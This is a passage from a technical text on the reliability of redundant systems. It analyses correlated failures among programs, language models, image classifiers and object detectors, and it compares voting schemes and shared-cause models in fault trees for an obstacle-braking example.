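where N is the number of demands, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two components' failures, and $n_{12}$ is the number of joint failures. It is 1 if the components fail on exactly the same demands and close to 0 if they fail independently. For the camera and the radar it is only 0.11, but even a small correlation matters when failures are rare, as the previous section showed.

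The correlation can also be low because one component fails much less often than the other. Suppose the camera misses 1% of obstacles and the radar 0.01%, and the camera misses every obstacle that the radar misses. The camera then prevents none of the radar's misses, but the correlation is only 0.1. If one component never fails during the test, the correlation is undefined.

Agreement when both are wrong is the share of joint failures on which two components give the same wrong output. If a question has k options and two wrong models each pick at random among the wrong ones, they agree 1/(k−1) of the time. When two of three models give the same wrong answer, a majority vote outputs it, but when all three answers differ, the combiner can detect the disagreement and send the case to a person. The measure doesn't show how often both components are wrong, so a pair with perfect agreement may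 still rarely fail together.

The Knight–Leveson z-statistic tests a whole group of components at once. If component i fails with probability $p_i$ and all fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same demand is

$$P_m = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j).$$

On T demands, independence predicts $\mu = T P_m$ demands with two or more failures. If the test finds K of them,

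$$z = \frac{K - \mu}{\sqrt{T P_m (1-P_m)}}.$$

A z value above 2.576 rejects independence at the 99% level. But z measures the strength of the evidence, not the degree of dependence, and it grows with the square root of the number of demands. K also counts a demand the same whether two of the 48 components fail on it or twenty.

Coverage is the share of demands on which at least one component is right, which is the success rate of a parallel system with a perfect combiner. Certainty is the share on which every component is right, which is the success rate of a series system. For the camera and the radar, coverage is 99.88% and certainty is 98.12%. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, argue that the reliability of any vote lies between the two. A vote can't pick a correct answer that no component gave, and it doesn't discard one that they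 all gave. These limits apply only to combiners that choose among the components' outputs. A combiner that averages positions could turn two boxes, one too far left and one too far right, into a correct one.

A group of components can easily have high coverage without being useful. Four programs that always answer A, B, C and D respectively have 100% coverage on any four-option test, but voting among them is no better than guessing. Adding a component never lowers coverage or raises certainty, so the gap between them tends to widen as the group grows.

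### Programs written to the same specification

The best-known experiment on joint failure tested programs written by people. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson examined N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a vote on their results. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile, without communicating with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

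In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 language models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. A program counted as failing on one of the million inputs if any of its 241 output bits differed from the reference program's.

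Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence (z = 29.2). The most common failures came from one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points when they form an obtuse triangle.

The published totals suggest that the joint failures were concentrated. They fit a pattern in which 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on ten more, which accounts for all 429. Under this pattern, a three-way vote fails on the 419 inputs whenever at least two of its members belong to the 18, as in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios. Another 46 trios contain the other pair and fail on the ten inputs. The remaining 11,844 should never fail, which matches the number that Ron and colleagues report.

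Voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of this benefit came from outvoting one very bad program, although Ron and colleagues take the reduction as strong evidence for N-version programming. The bad program failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs. The actual figure is over 400 times higher, even though coincident failures were less than four times as common as independence would predict. These ratios differ because most of the 115 coincidences expected under independence paired a failure of the bad program with a failure of another program.

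An engineer who could run the million tests could more simply have used one of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed, instead of having several programs vote. Voting is most useful against faults that testing has not found.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested solutions that twelve language models wrote to 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. The study discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share $F_i F_j / T$ failures on average. The score $Z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds that average. $Z$ averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs, and 66% of pairs shared significantly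 more failures than expected by chance.

On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average Z was 3.39, which Nogueira and colleagues interpreted as a stronger overlap. But Z equals the correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of tests. Each problem had about 21 edge cases and only ten ordinary tests, so two programs that fail on exactly the same inputs would score about 4.5 on the edge cases and 3 on the ordinary tests. The average correlation was roughly 0.8 on edge cases and 0.7 on ordinary tests, so most of the difference in Z comes from the number of tests.

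For each group of programs, they also compared the actual gain from majority voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Single programs solved 88% of the problems, three-way votes 90% and five-way votes 91%. Five-way voting achieved 0.44 of the gain expected under independence. By the paper's counts, only 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the others, so the 88% probably leaves out the edge cases.

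### Language models answering the same questions

Kim and colleagues compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, using 349 models and about 12,000 questions from the first, and 71 models and about 14,000 questions from the second. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (13% expected by chance) and 60% of the time on the second (33% expected by chance).

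Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, models with nothing in common will still choose it together. A mistake in the answer key can also make two models that answer correctly count as sharing an error. A plausible wrong option harms a voter as much as a shared flaw in the models does, while a mistake in the key only makes the components look worse than they are.

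Different suppliers can also sell nearly identical components. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An engineer who paired them for redundancy because they came from different suppliers would in effect have had one component.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show how such overlap affects a vote. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions.

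| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| All 15 models right (certainty) | 31.1% |
| Average model right | 74.6% |
| Majority vote right | 84.3% |
| Best model right | 90.5% |
| At least one model right (coverage) | 98.4% |

The vote beat the average model but not the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Weak members alone can't explain this, because if the fifteen models had failed independently with the same accuracies, at least eight of them would have been right on over 98% of questions. There would also have been about three questions that all fifteen answered correctly, but there were 95.

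When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, because each of those would count as complete agreement. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised rule for combining the answers can recover the group's collective knowledge, but their comparison supports this only for a simple majority vote. Giving more accurate models more weight might work better, although the engineer would need test results to set the weights.

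All fifteen models missed the same five questions. At least one of these failures came from the prompt rather than the models' knowledge, because the question asked about a specific resolution whose text the prompt did not include. Choosing different models would not remove this kind of failure, so it belongs in the fault tree as a separate basic event.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda et al., 2025) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between the results of five language models on 500 everyday calculations. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, failed on 55% and 48% of the tasks respectively. A correlation of 0.65 therefore implies that both failed on about 42% of the tasks, compared with 26% if their failures were independent. These figures count an answer as a failure unless it matched the rounded result of a calculator made by Omni Calculator, the company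 behind the benchmark. About a third of all errors were matters of rounding or precision, so an engineer whose system can tolerate a wrong last digit would have to recount the failures under a looser definition.

### Image classifiers and object detectors

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small neural networks to recognize handwritten letters or the objects in small photographs. The pairs varied in whether the two networks had the same training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights. In every combination, the correlation between the two networks' failures was between 0.57 and 0.74, and a statistical test rejected independence.

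Separate training data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. Changing the architecture by adding one layer, or using different initial weights, shifted the correlation by at most 0.01.

But the lower correlation did not lead to fewer joint failures, because the networks with separate data were also less accurate, at 89.7% instead of 91.2% for letters and about 66% instead of 72% for photographs. With these figures, the formula for joint failures gives about 6.5% of letters that both networks got wrong in either case, and an increase from about 23% to 26% for photographs. The loss of accuracy is puzzling because every network was supposed to have trained on half of the available data. Something besides the overlap in data may have differed between the groups.

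Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation was almost 1 among the images with the least uncertainty and between 0.23 and 0.45 among those with the most. When one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. A combiner that relies on agreement between confident networks will miss these failures.

They then tried to remove the correlation by training each network with a penalty for repeating the other's mistakes. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but it also reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

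On 92% of letters, at least three of five separately trained networks were right, which is hardly better than a single network's accuracy. If five networks with the same individual accuracy had failed independently, at least three would have been right on over 99% of letters. The paper gives 96% for the independent case, which does not match its own formula.

The correlation was much lower when the networks were given different images of the same object. Five networks were each given images of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and the average correlation between their failures was about 0.24. At least three of the five were right on 82% of digits, compared with 75% for the average single network. If their failures had been independent, at least three would have been right on 90%. The experiment had no control in which all five networks were given the same angle, so part of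 the difference from the result for letters may be due to the change of task.

Nagao and Machida tested both kinds of diversity on object detectors in a driving simulator. In one set-up, a single detector received images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. In the other, five different detectors received the same image. Nagao and Machida counted errors per object rather than per image, so that an image in which a detector found nine cars but missed one cyclist wouldn't count as a complete failure. Missed objects and false boxes counted as errors.

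| | One detector, one camera | Five cameras | Five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80.6% | 90.3% | 95.6% |
| Certainty | 80.6% | 68.7% | 62.8% |
| Detection score of a majority vote | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.559 |

The detection score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. Adding cameras raised coverage but made the vote worse. The test counted only objects visible from the central camera, which put the other four at a disadvantage, and even a single detector did much worse on their images. Combining different detectors worked better than adding cameras. A vote among four detectors scored 0.609, slightly above the best single detector's 0.588, but adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered the score below 0.588.

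Coverage and certainty also show how far a pair is from independence. The two detectors' error rates add up to (1 − coverage) + (1 − certainty). For a given sum, independence predicts the most joint errors when the two rates are equal, so the joint error rate should be at most

$$\left(\frac{2 - \text{coverage} - \text{certainty}}{2}\right)^2.$$

If their errors were independent, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of one family of detectors, would both be wrong on at most 3.6% of objects. They were both wrong on 14.5%, at least four times as many. FCOS and SSD, which differ more in design, would both be wrong on at most 3.9% if their errors were independent, but they were both wrong on 7.1%, at least 1.8 times as many.

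### Which kinds of diversity reduce shared failures

The studies use different measures, so only rows from the same study can be ranked against one another.

| What differs | Measure | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, in Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the possible gain from five-way voting | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language, in the same study | Share of the possible gain | 0.37 | 0.44 |
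| Style of prompt, in the same study | Share of the possible gain | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Coding agent, in Ron and colleagues | Pairs of faulty programs with identical failures | 65% | 55% |
| Programming language, in the same study | Pairs of faulty programs with identical failures | 63% | 55% |
| Company, in Kim and colleagues | Agreement when both are wrong | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Base architecture, in the same study | Agreement when both are wrong | 0.47 | 0.40 |
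| Training data, in Gottschalk and colleagues | Correlation, for letters | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Using different models gave the largest improvement for code but still lost more than half of the possible gain. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. An engineer who builds a redundant group by running one model several times with different prompts can expect about a quarter of the benefit predicted by a calculation that assumes independent failures.

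Groups of five programs from the same model were more reliable than mixed groups, at 94% compared with 91%, although voting improved them less. A group's reliability also depends on how good its members are, so replacing a strong model with a weaker one to add diversity can make the group less reliable overall.

Changing the architecture made no difference for the small networks of Gottschalk and colleagues but a clear difference for the detectors of Nagao and Machida, probably because one extra layer is a much smaller change than a switch to another family of detectors. A safety argument that cites "diverse architectures" should therefore specify how they differ and include the joint failures.

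The studies also disagree about whether better models share fewer failures. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate overall. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy had agreement about 5 percentage points higher on the first leaderboard and 13 on the second. In code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average Z of 0.80, compared with 2.40 for the most similar pair, two weak models.

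Both findings can be true because one concerns whether two models give the same wrong answer, and the other concerns whether they fail on the same inputs. Two strong models might rarely fail on the same input but give the same wrong answer when they do. A three-way vote among such models would rarely fail, but when it did, there would be no disagreement for the combiner to detect.

### What it costs to prove independence

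Testing the braking system's two detectors separately takes about 430 demands each, compared with about 61,000 for testing the pair together. But separate testing also requires proof that the two do not fail together too often, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that this proof takes as many demands as separate testing saves.

Suppose each of two redundant components fails with a small probability p. The correlation formula from the previous section then gives a joint failure probability of approximately

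$$p_{\text{system}} \approx p^2 + \rho p.$$

The second term is no larger than the first only if ρ is no larger than p. If the system's allowed failure probability is $p_{\text{tol}}$, each component's is $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, so the engineer also has to show that the correlation is below about $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$. For the two detectors, whose joint budget is 0.000049, this limit is 0.007.

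When the true correlation is zero, an estimate of it from N demands has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. To be confident that the correlation is below $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, the engineer needs $z/\sqrt{N} \le \sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, where z now stands for the value from the normal distribution that matches the chosen confidence level. This gives

$$N \ge \frac{z^2}{p_{\text{tol}}}.$$

Testing the whole system directly takes $-\ln(\alpha)/p_{\text{tol}}$ demands without a failure. Both formulas divide by $p_{\text{tol}}$, so the two tests need about the same amount of data.

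The paper describes a two-sided interval but gives the one-sided values of $z^2$, 2.706 for α = 5% and 13.831 for α = 0.01%, instead of the two-sided values, 3.84 and 15.14. One-sided values are defensible because only a positive correlation makes a parallel pair worse than independence predicts. For the braking system's detectors at 95% confidence, the correlation test takes about 55,000 demands with the one-sided value and 78,000 with the two-sided one, so the choice doesn't change the conclusion.

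The two tests need about the same amount of data because a parallel pair fails only when both components fail, and these joint failures are equally rare whichever statistic is used. The correlation test gives a slightly weaker result. If it shows only that ρ is at most p, the system's failure probability could still be $p^2 + p^2$, twice the permitted value.

On their most favourable assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that directly testing whether a self-driving car's perception system is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. Even the networks that viewed digits from different angles had an average correlation of about 0.24.

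Showing that components are not independent takes much less testing than showing that they are. If the camera and the radar each missed 1% of obstacles with a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss about five of the first 1,000, compared with an expected 0.1 if their failures were independent. An engineer can therefore run a short joint test before a long one and drop a pair that fails it. If a test on 1,000 obstacles finds no joint failures, the pair's failure probability has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.003, thirty times the 0.0001 expected under independence.

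## Recalculating system failure with shared causes

An engineer who has counted how often the components in each minimal cut set fail together can use those counts directly in the fault tree. Often, though, the engineer doesn't have the counts they need. They may have tested components in pairs but want to build a group of three, or tested them in light fog but need a figure for dense fog. They then have to assume a model of how joint failures arise. Four models are in common use, and they can give quite different answers from the same test data.

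### Correlation between two components

For two components that each fail with probability p and whose failures have correlation ρ, the earlier formula gives a joint failure probability of

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

The engineer assumes only the value of ρ. In the braking system, ρ = 0.1 raises the detectors' joint miss probability from 0.0001 to 0.00109. The table shows the effect on the whole system.

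| Minimal cut set | Independent detectors | Detectors with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector and radar classifier | 0.0001 | 0.00109 |
| Tracker | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Combiner | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Brakes | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Total | 0.000211 | 0.001201 |

The system now misses about one obstacle in 830 instead of one in 4,700. The detectors account for 91% of the misses, so improving them now helps much more than improving the tracker. Under independence, the tracker mattered as much as the pair of detectors, but halving its failure probability now lowers the total by only 4%. Halving both detectors' miss rates lowers the total by 47% if the correlation stays the same. The pair's term falls by about half because ρp is now much larger than p². Under independence, it would fall by three quarters.

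Shared causes also reduce each detector's budget. If the detectors failed independently, each could miss 0.7% of obstacles and the pair would stay within its budget of 0.000049. With ρ = 0.1, each can miss only 0.05%.

A third detector helps less if its failures are correlated with those of the first two. Gottschalk and colleagues extend the calculation to three components in parallel by treating the first two as one component, which fails when both do, and correlating its failures with the third's. If that correlation is also 0.1, all three detectors miss 0.00034 of obstacles. The third detector therefore removes about two thirds of the pair's joint misses, while an independent one would remove 99%. The engineer also has to measure this correlation, because the correlations between individual detectors do not determine it.

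The formula is the right choice for a single redundant pair tested under the conditions of use. It is incomplete for larger groups, and the other models complete it in different ways.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often assume that a fixed fraction of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group, and that the remaining failures are independent. IEC 61508 includes this method for hardware. The fraction is usually called β, but Tunctürk and colleagues, who apply the method to language models, write γ.

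For components with the same failure probability p, the shared cause occurs with probability γp. When it does not occur, each component fails independently with probability

$$p_i = \frac{p - \gamma p}{1 - \gamma p},$$

which keeps its overall failure probability at p. A two-out-of-three vote then fails with probability

$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma p)\,(3p_i^2 - 2p_i^3).$$

With p = 5% and γ = 0.3, the shared cause has a probability of 1.5%, and $p_i$ is 3.55%. The vote fails on 1.86% of demands, compared with 0.73% if all failures were independent. Four fifths of these failures come from the shared cause, so adding voters has little effect. A five-way vote would still fail on 1.54% of demands.

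In a fault tree, the shared cause is an ordinary basic event, which appears under each component it disables. Like the shared power supply in the earlier example, it is a minimal cut set by itself.

An engineer can estimate γ by testing both components on the same inputs. The camera and the radar each missed 100 obstacles, and both missed 12 of them. Chance would explain about one of those 12, so γ is about 11/100. When failures are rare, γ and ρ are nearly equal, so γ = 0.1 gives almost the same total for the braking system as ρ = 0.1.

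The beta factor suits a cause that defeats every component, such as a blocked lens on a shared camera or a prompt that leaves out the document needed to answer the question. It works less well for an obstacle that is hard to see, because some detectors may still find it. It is also useful early in a design, before the components have been tested together, when the engineer wants to know how much shared failure the design can tolerate.

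### Inputs that vary in difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models programs that separate teams write to one specification. A development process could have produced many different programs. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program picked at random from these fails on x. For a neural network, one can think of retraining it many times from different random starting weights and recording how often the network fails on a given image.

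Two programs developed separately fail independently *on any given input*, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where p is the average difficulty. The joint failure probability therefore exceeds the product by exactly the variance of the difficulty. Two teams that never speak to each other still produce programs that fail together, unless every input is equally hard.

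Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with a failure probability of 50%, and the rest are easy, with one of 0.5%. A single component fails on 0.995% of inputs. Two components both fail with probability

$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.005^2 = 0.00252,$$

about 25 times the product of 0.000099. Nearly all joint failures come from the hard inputs, where each further component in parallel only halves the failure probability.

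Voting helps even less. A three-way vote fails on 0.51% of inputs, about half as many as a single component. Adding more components to the vote cannot lower this below roughly 0.5%, because the majority is still wrong half the time on hard inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee also give a condition under which several versions are better than one. For a three-way vote, the model's formula puts it at

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)] > 0.$$

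A majority vote is wrong less often than a single component on inputs with a difficulty below one half, and more often on inputs with a difficulty above one half.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the components to come from different development methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each has its own difficulty function, and

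$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = p_A p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for method A and a different 1% are hard for method B, with the same failure probabilities as before. Both components then fail with probability 0.0000745, about a quarter less than under independence. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the probability rises to 0.00032, more than three times the probability under independence. In this example, joint failure is less likely than under independence only if the methods share less than 1% of their hard inputs.

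*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies this model to image classifiers. Its claim that different difficulty functions lead to negatively correlated failures is too strong. In the example where the two functions share only a tenth of the hard inputs, the failures are still positively correlated. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood claims only that deliberate diversity makes it *theoretically possible* to do better than independence. He reaches the same result for hardware whose failure probability varies with its environment. Fog that makes every detector less reliable is an example.

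Both versions of the model describe an average over all the components that a process might produce. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that this average does not predict the result for a specific pair. Two particular networks may share many more failures than average, or far fewer, so the model is more useful for choosing how to develop components than for approving the ones that go into the car.

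Difficulty is easier to measure for learned components than it was for programs written by people, because an engineer can train ten networks and count how many fail on each image. Squaring the share that fails overstates the probability that two networks both fail, an error that counting pairs avoids. If five of the ten networks fail on an image, the squared share is 0.25, but only 20 of the 90 ordered pairs fail together, or 0.22.

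An engineer can also account for input difficulty throughout a fault tree by treating hard and easy inputs as separate types of demand, each with its own tree. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each, does this automatically. Portinale and Bobbio (1999) show how to convert any fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each component becomes a single node, even if it appears several times in the tree, and each gate becomes a table. The engineer can then add difficulty as another node that affects several components.

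The network can also compute how likely each possible cause is, given that the system has failed. In Portinale and Bobbio's example, an industrial controller with three channels and a voter, the voter has a 2.6% chance of being faulty, which rises to 11.8% if the system has failed. By the same reasoning, when the braking system with ρ = 0.1 misses an obstacle, there is a 91% chance that both detectors missed it.

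### A shared score with a cutoff

Difficulty usually comes in more than two grades. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each language model a hidden score on each question:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j.$$

All models share U, which represents how easy the question is, while $\xi_j$ is specific to model j. U and the $\xi_j$ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. A model answers wrongly when its score falls below a cutoff τ. Setting $\tau = \Phi^{-1}(p)$, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, gives each model an error probability of p. Statisticians call this way of linking variables a Gaussian copula.

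The model gives a lower bound on the probability that a majority vote fails on a true-or-false question when the voting models all have the same p and ρ. The derivation has four steps.

1. Fix the shared part at U = u. The models then fail independently, each with probability $\Phi\bigl((\tau - \sqrt{\rho}\,u)/\sqrt{1-\rho}\bigr)$.
2. If very many models vote, the share that is wrong is practically equal to this probability, so the majority is wrong when the probability exceeds one half.
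3. That happens when the expression inside Φ is positive, which means $u < \tau/\sqrt{\rho}$.
4. Since U is a standard normal variable, the probability of this is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

With p = 20% and ρ = 0.5, τ is −0.84 and the floor is 11.7%. A three-way vote fails on about 16.1% of questions, so adding more models can remove at most about a quarter of its failures. If the models were independent, a three-way vote would fail on 10.4% of questions, and adding more models would bring the failure rate toward zero.

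This floor is for a majority vote, and other rules have different floors. Suppose a system has a very large group of detectors with the same p and ρ, and brakes when at least a quarter of them report a pedestrian. It then misses a pedestrian only if more than three quarters of the detectors do, which happens 3.1% of the time. However, this rule causes more false alarms than a majority vote.

The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the hidden scores, not between the failures, and the two can differ widely. A score correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a failure correlation of 0.29 when p is 20%, but only 0.12 when p is 1%. Using the failure correlation of 0.29 in the formula would give a floor of about 6%, half the right value. To find ρ, Turkmen and colleagues measure how often two models are wrong together and solve for the score correlation that gives this joint probability.

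For twelve language models tested on 8,366 true-or-false questions made from a medical exam, the average score correlation was 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. At p = 20%, correlations of 0.75 and 0.45 give floors of 17% and 10%, so mixing families helps more than adding more models from one family.

Turkmen and colleagues then generated artificial errors from the fitted model and counted how many of the twelve models failed at once. The counts closely matched the real ones. This is a useful check because they had fitted only the pairs, but they used the same questions for the fit and the comparison. It also provides little evidence about the rare questions that almost every model gets wrong, which matter most in a safety analysis.

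The same study shows that combining models can improve only slightly on a strong single model. Turkmen and colleagues chose five models for the information each added to the others, and combined their answers using the best rule they could estimate from the data. The group was wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one run, the best single model was wrong on 16.9%.

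Only this one of the four models carries over naturally from one stress level to another. If the scores are the components' failure thresholds on a suitable scale, then τ is the stress, and more noise raises τ without changing ρ. The earlier detectors, for example, each fail on 1% of frames at noise 10 and 10% at noise 14. With a score correlation of 0.5, two of them in parallel fail on 0.13% of frames at noise 10 and 3.2% at noise 14. The pair therefore reaches its 1% limit between the two noise levels, whereas it would reach it at 14 if the detectors failed independently.

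The failure correlation rises from 0.12 to 0.25 over this range. An engineer who measured 0.12 at noise 10 and used it at noise 14 would predict joint failures on 2.1% of frames instead of 3.2%. The constant score correlation is an assumption, so it is worth running a short joint test at the higher stress as well.

### Same pairs, different answers for three

The last three models are closely related because each assumes a different distribution of difficulty across inputs. In the beta-factor model, every component fails on a few inputs, and all the other inputs are equally easy. In the hard-and-easy example, each component fails on the hard inputs half the time. In the score model, difficulty varies smoothly from easy to hard.

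This matters as soon as a group has three members. If every pair fails together with probability $q_2$ and all three fail with probability $q_3$, a two-out-of-three vote fails with probability

$$3q_2 - 2q_3.$$

Testing pairs of components gives $q_2$ but little information about $q_3$. In the table, each component fails on 1% of demands. In every row except the first, each pair fails together on 0.13% of demands.

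| Model | All three fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| Beta factor, γ = 0.12 | 0.12% | 0.14% |
| 0.5% of inputs hard, with failure probability 50% | 0.06% | 0.27% |
| Shared score, ρ = 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.32% |
| No model, only the pair data | 0% to 0.13% | 0.13% to 0.39% |

Of the three shared-cause models, the beta factor gives the highest failure probability for a parallel group but the lowest for a vote, where the shared score gives a probability more than twice as high. No single model is therefore conservative for every design.

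An engineer can usually choose between the two models by counting triple failures in the joint test. In 10,000 demands, the beta factor predicts about twelve and the shared score about four. Without that count, it is safer to use whichever model gives the higher failure probability for the design, or the upper end of the range in the last row.

### Predicting a vote among three classifiers

Nafreen, Bhattacharya and Fiondella, in *Architecture-based Software Reliability incorporating Fault Tolerant Machine Learning* (2020), tried to predict a two-out-of-three vote from the accuracies of its members and their pairwise correlations. Their formula fills the gap left by the pairs with a particular choice of how often all three classifiers are right. For three equal components with reliability r,

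$$\Pr(\text{all three work}) = r^3\beta^2, \qquad \beta = 1 + \rho\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

Here β is the factor by which correlation raises the chance that both components in a pair work, and is unrelated to the beta factor. With the figures in the table above, the formula gives 0.14% for the vote, the same result as the beta factor gives. It therefore also assumes that most shared failures involve all three components.

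Nafreen and colleagues tested the formula on NASA's simulated data on aircraft engine wear. Three standard types of learned classifier (a support vector machine, a neural network and a naive Bayes classifier) had to recommend maintenance when an engine had fewer than 70 cycles of life left. The researchers compared the predicted and actual reliability of the classifiers' vote at 200 points as the amount of training data grew.

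The errors ranged from −0.09 to 0.11 and became smaller with more data. An error of 0.1 may be tolerable when comparing rough designs, but it is too large for a component that is allowed to fail on only 1% of demands. The formula gave no answer at 18 of the 200 points. It is valid only if all three classifiers are right together no more often than two of them are, and very high correlations can violate this condition.

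Some of the error may come from the correlations. The formula requires correlations between failures, but Nafreen and colleagues describe theirs as correlations between the classifiers' classifications and explain their rise by the growing accuracy. Two classifiers that are nearly always right give highly correlated outputs whether or not their few mistakes coincide.

In a simulated control loop with two other components, the system was also less reliable with the vote (68.48%) than with the support vector machine alone (73.95%). The paper ranks the vote second, but it reports a higher reliability with naive Bayes alone (69.90%).

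### Three language models and a voter that can fail

Tunctürk and colleagues combine a beta factor with two further sources of doubt. Each model's failure probability is an interval, calculated with HIP-LLM, and the voter can fail too. If the voter fails with probability $\theta_V$ and at least two models fail with probability $P_2$, the system fails with probability

$$\theta_V + (1-\theta_V)P_2.$$

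They applied this to the three models that read hazard statements for nine chemical substances. In their main calculation, they assumed that substances with two or more hazard statements make up 80% of demands, that the models fail independently, and that the voter fails on 0.1% of demands. They compared the result with an interval fitted directly to the votes on the same runs.

| | Failure probability, counting every call | Failure probability, counting substances |
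|---|---|---|
| Best single model, GPT-5-mini | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |
| Vote, fitted to its actual results | 1.2% to 5.0% | 0.4% to 32.2% |

With every call counted, the calculated interval for the vote begins almost where the interval for GPT-5-mini, the best model, ends. The vote was clearly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the middle model, at 8.2% to 12.6%, and far better than the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. But a designer using only one model would choose GPT-5-mini, so the vote has to beat that model to justify the extra models. It doesn't clearly do so, because the two weaker models can outvote the strongest.

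Raising γ from 0 to 1 only widened the interval for the vote from 3.6–6.2% to 3.6–7.2%. The change is small because, when components differ in quality, Tunctürk and colleagues define γ as a fraction of the strongest model's failures, and GPT-5-mini hardly ever fails. So the calculation leaves out any weakness shared only by the two weaker models, Qwen and Gemini. Such a weakness could matter, because if Qwen failed on every demand that Gemini failed on, the vote would fail at least as often as Gemini alone under the calculation's criterion for a failed vote. An engineer with unequal components should therefore give each pair its own shared cause.

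The calculation also counts any two failures as a failure of the vote. This is a simplification, because the voter decides on each hazard statement separately, so two models can leave out different statements without affecting the result. It made little difference in this test because Gemini returned no statements at all when it failed, so one omission by Qwen on the same run would have been enough to lose a statement.

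The voter's reliability matters much more than γ. If the voter fails on 5% of demands, the system fails on 8.3% to 10.8%, and the vote loses most of its advantage over Gemini.

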